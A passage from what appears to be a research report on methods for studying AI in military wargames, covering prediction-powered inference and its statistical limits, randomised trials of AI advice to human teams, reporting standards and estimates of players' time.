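Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply it to studies of human behaviour, treating people as the gold standard and the model's predictions as potentially informative observations. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a framework for using these models in economics, likewise concludes that simulated subjects should amplify human ones, not replace them.

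Researchers can give the model less weight when it predicts poorly. With a weight of $\lambda$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{other}}-\bar f_{\text{matched}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the experts' average and the two $\bar f$ terms are the model's averages. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the model.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much this helps. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the human outcomes and $r$ is the correlation between human and model outcomes, then with the best weight, $n$ human games and $N$ further model games, the variance of the estimate is

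$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

As $N$ grows, the fraction approaches 1, so $n$ human teams become worth about $n/(1-r^2)$ teams. For 48 teams:

| Correlation $r$ | Equivalent number of teams |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 253 |

The correlation $r$ measures how well the model distinguishes the games in which people fire from those in which they don't. If all 48 teams play the same scenario, the model can distinguish them only by who the players are. The models in the Taiwan game did not respond to such differences, which suggests that $r$ would be close to zero. Using a varied set of crises gives the model other differences on which to base its predictions. Averaging several runs of the model on each version also helps by reducing noise in the predictions.

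Human unpredictability limits how closely a model's predictions can correlate with what teams do. Suppose experts have a 10% chance of firing in half of the versions and a 50% chance in the other half. A model that predicted these probabilities perfectly would still reach a correlation of only 0.44, because it could not predict which particular teams would fire. Using its predictions, the 48 teams would give an estimate as precise as 59 teams would without them.

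Adding model predictions to human data has so far increased the effective sample size only slightly. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Another project, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%. Both results imply a correlation of about 0.35 between model predictions and human responses. A similar gain in a study with 48 teams would be equivalent to adding about six more, which is worth having if the model runs are cheap, but the study would still be small.

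With few human games, the method can make the estimate worse, because researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that errors in the weight can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed outcomes, the method helps only if $r$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or about 0.15 with 48 teams. The threshold rises to about 0.21 if researchers choose the weight on one half of the teams and apply it to the other, which avoids making the estimate look more certain than it is. Splitting the teams between a treatment group and a control group raises the two thresholds to about 0.21 and 0.32. All four are only a rough guide for yes-or-no decisions, which are not normally distributed.

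For estimating a treatment effect, the relevant correlation between model predictions and human responses is the one within each group. If a model predicts only that experts fire more often after a sinking, it adds no information within the group that reads about the sinking. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides estimators for randomised experiments of this kind that are unbiased even in small samples.

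Without a correction from human data, researchers can't assume which way a model will err. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* found that model responses shrank treatment effects towards zero, while Hullman and colleagues cite two large collections of experiments in which models exaggerated them. A model that is accurate on most cases can still bias the results. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, predictions that were 90% accurate biased an estimated relationship by about 30% because the errors were not spread evenly.

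The method works only if researchers choose the human-played versions at random from the full set, or correct for how they chose them. The same model must play both sets with the same instructions, and its developer must not have trained it on the results. The teams must be independent, and there must be enough of them to estimate the gap. Most importantly, the correction adjusts the model's results to match those of the people who played. If retired officials in a seminar are more cautious than a wartime cabinet, the corrected estimate will be too cautious as well.

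### Randomising the advice

Researchers can test how AI advice affects a staff by randomly assigning human teams to work without AI, with the system the staff actually uses, or with a version the researchers have altered. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* describes unclassified games in which intelligence officers use selected AI assistants. These games would be suitable if the assistants were given to only some of the teams, chosen at random.

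Teams without AI should receive the same documents and the same amount of time, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of extra information. Another group could receive the model's text from a human analyst, which would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of knowing that a machine wrote it.

The altered version shows how strongly the teams follow the advice. Suppose that the deployed model recommends a strike in 20% of crises and a more hawkish version in 60%, and that the teams strike in 14% and 26% of crises respectively. The share of the change in advice that reaches the decisions is

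$$\frac{26\%-14\%}{60\%-20\%}=0.3$$

If a new model recommended strikes in 30% of crises, researchers could predict, without repeating the human games, that the teams' rate would rise by about three percentage points. That prediction assumes the new model is no more persuasive than the old one and that teams respond to small changes in advice as they do to large ones.

Researchers could instead make the adviser less accurate, for example by having it misidentify a ship's cargo. Because they planted the error, they could count how many teams act on it and how many check the original manifest. This would test the kind of failure behind the reported plan to intercept a Chinese ship. The players should hear only what a real staff would hear about the system's reliability, since a specific warning would make them unusually careful. Afterwards, the researchers should tell the players what they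 altered.

These trials need far more teams than the four rooms of players in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Detecting a rise in strikes from 10% to 14% would take about 1,000 teams in each group, and even a rise from 14% to 26% would take about 170. The altered, very hawkish adviser is useful here, like the deliberately strong exploit in the cyber experiment, because if it doesn't change decisions, a mildly hawkish one probably won't either.

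Giving each team several short, separate incidents would further reduce the number of teams needed. If each team handles eight incidents in a session, and decisions by the same team have a correlation of 0.2, about 50 teams per group would be enough to detect the larger difference. The incidents must not depend on one another, because a strike in an early incident would then affect decisions in the later ones.

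After the separate incidents, a longer game against a live opponent could show how the effects build up. The AI-run Russia that Wolfe describes was an off-the-shelf system with some extra prompting and a weighted list of Russian priorities. A similar system could give every team an opponent with the same instructions, but its biases would affect every game, so researchers should repeat some games with human opponents.

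### What to report and what it costs

A wargame study should report enough detail for readers to rebuild the game. For every response, Chupilkin stored the model's identifier, its provider, the time and a fingerprint of the prompt. A wargame study should add the full brief, any system prompt, the menu of options, the scoring rule and the number of refusals. It should also shuffle the order of the options, as Jensen and colleagues did, and report nuclear use per decision, per side and per game.

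Epstein proposes a standard statement about adjudication that covers the method, the judge's full specification and instructions, how well different judges agree, and how much of the final score depends on the judge. It also reports the results of a human audit, the number of rulings behind each conclusion, and how often the judge reverses its own rulings. His own statement is incomplete because he did not record the exact model versions or their temperature, and no person had audited the rulings. Researchers can't recover such details later if they don't log them from the start.

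A staff building a safety case could use much of the same material, but would get little from a published average without the underlying records.

Human time is the main cost. The table assumes teams of four or five people who play for three hours, as in the cyber experiment:

| Study | Size | Players' time |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial experiment | 1,600 model-only games | None |
| Mixed subjects design | 48 expert teams | About 650 hours |
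| Advice trial | Three groups of 50 teams | About 2,000 hours |
| Matched games, ten-point margin | 214 expert teams | About 2,900 hours |

The cyber experiment by Schneider and colleagues took about 1,700 hours of players' time, so the advice trial is only slightly more ambitious than a study researchers have already run. The table leaves out recruitment, travel and scenario writing. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* recommends several short games instead of one expensive game that is "often too big to fail". It also warns that designers tend to build starting conditions in which every choice leads to war. Any of these studies should therefore include some crises that a sensible government could easily settle.

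League and Dawson's full programme would need much more, including a lot of computing power, classified information and access to senior leaders. They want to store models locally so that suppliers can't update them during a study, but they acknowledge this would rule out the newest commercial models, which may be the ones decision-makers use. They expect the work to require cooperation between wargaming institutions, universities, AI developers and the US national laboratories, one of which employs them both. Their first study needs none of this, and a university group could run it now. Senior leaders' time is better spent on matched games and advice trials, which need human participants.
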